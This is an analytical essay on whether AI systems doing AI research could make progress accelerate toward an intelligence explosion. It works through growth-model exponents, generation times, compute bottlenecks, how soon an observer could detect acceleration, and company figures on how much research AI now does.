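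They use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate has increased tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, when the software is 10^(1/0.39), or about 370, times as good as at the start. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed for training, all 8.5 take about 17 months. A year of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks. Solving the equation exactly also gives 17 months, and in that solution A becomes infinite two months later.

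The calculation holds hardware fixed. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build.

### Where the estimates come from

For λ and β, Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill published in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of training efficiency with the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which there would be no explosion.

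Li and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the first interval to show how this uncertainty affects timing. The distribution gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait until the equation reaches infinity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years. The long waits come from values of r just above 1, where progress accelerates very slowly.

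A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers duplicate one another's work and need time to coordinate. Ord points out that Charles Jones, who introduced this kind of growth theory in 1995, assumed that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and the model no longer predicts an explosion. The central estimates therefore imply acceleration only because their λ is above the limit Jones assumed.

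That doesn't settle the matter, because we can't change one exponent and assume the other stays the same. When labour and software have both grown steadily, the data determine the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 has the same ratio as Chan's values and would fit a steady history equally well. Real histories are uneven, so they provide some information about each exponent, though the wide intervals suggest only a little. Someone who accepts Jones's limit should therefore fit β again. If r stays at 1.39, progress still accelerates, but it takes 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times faster, and the software has to become about 3,900 times better before it does.

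The high λ may also mean that the number of authors is a poor measure of research labour. If labour grew 1.5 times as fast as the number of authors, the true r would be 1.39/1.5, or about 0.93. If it grew more slowly, the true r would be higher than 1.39. Chan and colleagues explain that the error can go either way, depending on whether people in neighbouring fields contributed and how fast their numbers grew.

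Growth in compute also complicates estimates of r, because companies expanded their hardware while software improved, and some software improvements depend on scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. An estimate that attributes all of these gains to research will be too high for a period in which hardware stays fixed. The estimates also use training efficiency, although the number of AI systems available to do research depends more directly on how much compute each one needs to run. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would raise r.

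Even good estimates would have to hold under very different conditions. Economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year. A take-off would involve growth at least several times as fast, with far more research labour than anyone has observed. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

### Growth without a vertical asymptote

Ord agrees that AI research by AI systems could accelerate, but he argues that reaching infinity in a finite time is much harder than the standard equation suggests. (His paper uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. With Chan's values that is 1.39, almost the same as λ/β, but only because β happens to be close to 1.)

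In the standard equation, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite, because the equation uses a power of A. If dA/dt = A log A instead, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A increases, so A overtakes every exponential curve but is finite on every date. Ord thinks this formula could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another.

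His main argument concerns generation time, the time one round of the loop takes. A developer has to build an AI system before the system can help build its successor, so progress comes in steps. Suppose each round takes three months and multiplies A by 2 the first time, then by 4, by 8, by 16 and so on. After one year the software is 1,024 times as good as at the start, and after two years it is about 69 billion times as good. This is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite after two years because there have been only eight rounds, each multiplying it by a finite amount.

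The result changes if the rounds get shorter fast enough. Suppose the first round takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into eight months, and A becomes infinite even if every round adds only the same small amount. If the rounds instead take one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, their total length grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. Ord proves that A can have a vertical asymptote only if both the total length of the rounds is finite and the total improvement is infinite.

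He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Rewriting the program that surrounds a model can take seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out if nothing else changes. He considers the following sequence plausible:

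1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI systems take over more of the work, generation times fall, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. Generation times stop falling, and growth settles at a new, much faster exponential rate.
4. AI approaches some limit, and growth slows down.

Li and colleagues reached a compatible result for the standard equation. They assumed that research labour depends on how good the software was some time earlier, because a company needs time to put an improvement into use. Any fixed delay limits the acceleration enough to remove the vertical asymptote, but whether progress accelerates still depends on r. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r during each delay. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, that logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so A still grows faster than any exponential.

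Ord's argument therefore gives little reassurance about safety. He notes that a tenfold increase in speed would fit a decade of progress into each year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. His argument matters more for interpreting data. Falling doubling times are evidence that growth is faster than exponential, but they don't show that it is heading for a vertical asymptote. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, its doubling time would keep falling, but its capability would never become infinite.

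### Whether compute holds research back

The standard equation also leaves out experiments. Researchers find better software largely by running experiments, which take compute, and a company with millions of AI researchers might not have enough compute to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For an example with equal weights, let L be research labour and K be compute for experiments, each relative to its present level:

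speed of progress = (½L^p + ½K^p)^(1/p), with p = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose labour increases a hundredfold and compute stays the same. If σ is 2, progress becomes 30 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, it becomes almost twice as fast, and adding more labour could never make it more than twice as fast. Fixed compute sets such a limit whenever σ is below 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on four leading AI companies and got opposite results from two versions of the model. When they used each company's total research compute, σ was above 1, meaning that labour and compute were substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which increases the compute needed for a full-scale experiment, σ was below 1. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone can't produce a take-off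 if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. More efficient software wouldn't solve this problem by itself, since it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. The evidence from scaling laws is mixed. Marin's small runs predicted the loss of a far larger one almost exactly, while Kaplan's advice on model size failed when developers applied it to larger models. The transformer might have looked like a minor improvement to anyone who tested it only at low compute. Better theories of training could make take-off more likely, because researchers would need fewer large experiments.

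Tasks that only people can do may also slow research down. If AI systems did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast. Automating the last few tasks therefore brings the largest gains, and a single task that is hard to automate can prevent them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If people answered instantly, the sessions would finish five times as fast, though the research they support might speed up by much less.

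Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far time-consuming steps would limit progress. A large training run can take three months or more. Developers could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how much time either method could save.

### How long an ideal observer would need

Li and colleagues worked out how soon an observer could tell an accelerating loop from steady growth. In their model, AI research produces improvements that arrive at random times, and each one multiplies A by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays the same under steady growth but gets shorter with every improvement in an accelerating loop. The observer records the first n waiting times and decides which process produced them, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

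Suppose each improvement makes the software 10% better, and software quality initially grows fast enough to double every 4.5 months. A doubling takes about 7.3 such improvements, so the first improvement arrives after 0.62 months, or 19 days, on average. With Chan's values, each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by 1.1^0.39, or 1.038, so the average wait shrinks by less than 4% each time. Individual waits vary far more, since a wait that averages 19 days can easily last 5 days or 40, so an observer needs many of them to detect the change.

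For small changes, the number needed is approximately

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where z is 1.645 for an error of 5%, and ℓ is the natural logarithm of 1.038, or 0.0372. This gives 3.19 × 8.98 = 28.6, so about 29 improvements. The exact calculation shows that 29 are just too few, with an error of 5.4%, and that 30 bring it down to 4.5%.

The average time until the nth improvement is

w(1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

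where w is the first average wait and q is 1/1.038, or 0.9635. For 30 improvements this comes to 11.4 months. Adding up all the waits without end gives w/(1 − q), or 17.0 months, which is the average time until the model reaches infinity. When the observer decides, about 5.6 months remain on average. The software is already 17 times as good as at the start, and progress is three times as fast.

The next table gives the exact results for improvements of other sizes, with the same initial growth rate. Times are averages in months, and the last column gives the time left until infinity.

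| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Time until the decision | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| a doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| a tenfold increase | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer gets more warning when progress comes in small steps, because there are more steps to count. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the observer can't decide until the take-off is almost over.

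Real observers would do worse, because Li and colleagues deliberately made the problem easy. Their observer sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows the original arrival rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. The acceleration also begins with the first observation, whereas a real observer would have to find out when it started. If the observer doesn't know the original rate, Li and colleagues expect the number of improvements needed to rise by a factor of about 1.59, though they haven't proved it. In the 10% example, the observer would then need about 46 improvements, which would take about 14 months and leave three months. If the acceleration may be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough. The model also leaves out deployment delays and compute shortages.

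Even counting improvements is difficult. Li and colleagues mention a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts, all produced by one of OpenAI's models, that the company released in October 2026. The manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results, and the maintainers withdrew three of them when someone found a sign error. It isn't obvious whether to count these as 722 improvements, 719, 372 or fewer. Many software improvements also never become public.

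The test also tells us less about causes than about speed. It could severely test the claim that improvements arrive at a constant rate. But improvements would also arrive faster if a company bought more hardware or hired more people, and an observer who saw only the arrival times couldn't distinguish these causes from a loop driven by AI. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will reach a vertical asymptote unless we already know the form of the equation, because slow growth can later become fast and fast growth can become slow.

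### What the models predict before take-off

These accounts differ most in their predictions for a period when AI labour grows quickly and other inputs don't. In the table, "doubling time" is how long software quality takes to double.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equation, r above 1 | With AI doing the research and hardware fixed, each doubling is shorter than the last (24% shorter with Chan's values) | Doubling times that stay the same or lengthen under those conditions |
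| Standard equation, r below 1 | Under the same conditions, each doubling takes longer | Doubling times that keep falling |
| A floor on generation time | Growth speeds up while rounds get shorter, then settles at a faster exponential rate | Growth that keeps speeding up long after rounds have stopped getting shorter |
| Compute as a bottleneck | Extra AI labour helps little unless compute for experiments grows too | Teams with more AI labour and the same compute that progress many times faster |
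| Tasks that stay hard to automate | The remaining human work takes up a growing share of the time, and total speed barely rises | Large gains in total speed while people still do much of the work at their old pace |

None of these observations would be conclusive alone. A defender of an r above 1 could attribute constant doubling times to a shortage of compute. That wouldn't be ad hoc if the defender also predicted that more compute would restore the acceleration. Observations could count against Ord's forecast of a floor on generation time, but not against his theorem, which is mathematics. He suggests that governments require companies to report how long their rounds of training take.

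Whether progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the measure. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale. That scale is logarithmic, so the same history is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A forecaster who chooses a scale after seeing the data can find acceleration, or none, almost at will. A particular problem with time horizons is that a system that never failed on METR's kinds of task would have an infinite time horizon, but might still be poor at creative research and have no effect on generation times.

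### The evidence so far

The companies' own figures show that AI systems are rapidly taking over research work. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research report that Anthropic rates the role of AI on a six-step scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By its count, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In over 90% of the work, AI systems did large parts under close human direction or played a greater role. At OpenAI, AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to Li and colleagues, and 5.7 by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

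These are measures of something that may be related to E, while the models are about A. But we can use the standard equation to calculate what the OpenAI figures should mean for progress. If we assume, unrealistically, that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's and that the number of people stayed the same, total labour rose 63%, from 4.1 to 6.7 workdays per person. If software quality kept doubling every 4.5 months, it rose 59% in the same three months, which made new ideas harder to find. With Chan's values for λ and β, progress in November should have been about 25% faster than in August. With a λ of 1 and the same β, it should have been only about 2% faster. The first pair of values leads to an explosion and the second doesn't, but a few months of noisy data on software progress could hardly distinguish their predictions.

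The closest thing to a measurement of A comes from METR. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's models have recently improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI systems used inside the company have probably contributed. This is what early feedback would look like. The speed-up is unlikely to come only from the 26% of the work that Claude leads. If that work had taken no time and people had done the rest at their old speed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. AI systems also help with the rest, so they could account for the doubling, but more compute could have contributed as well.

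Other evidence suggests that research as a whole is speeding up less than the best figures imply. In Naam's comparison, growth was much slower on OpenAI's real research tasks than on METR's suite, and METR staff found AI systems weaker at work that requires judgement. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. People still set the main research directions and make the most important decisions. In one Anthropic project, however, AI systems designed every experiment, and people's only significant contribution was choosing the direction.

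Chan and colleagues judge that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold for take-off, relying on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems could keep accelerating progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. By that standard, the faster improvement at Anthropic isn't enough to show take-off, because the company's outside inputs have been growing too. Answering the question requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this.

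Companies currently choose what to publish and define their own measures. Pistillo and colleagues propose a common standard, but its first measures focus on how much review and decision-making companies hand over to AI. Sarma and colleagues likewise suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI systems automate more than half of AI research or complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. Such signs are useful for judging how much control people still have, but less useful for judging acceleration. If r is below 1, progress would slow down even if AI systems did all the research.

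A better test would be a period in which companies stopped adding compute while AI systems took over more of the research. If compute is the bottleneck, progress should slow soon after companies stop adding hardware. If r is above 1 and labour can replace compute, doubling times should keep falling once AI systems do nearly all the research. No leading company has reported results from such a period, and any company that expects more hardware to help has a strong reason to keep buying it.
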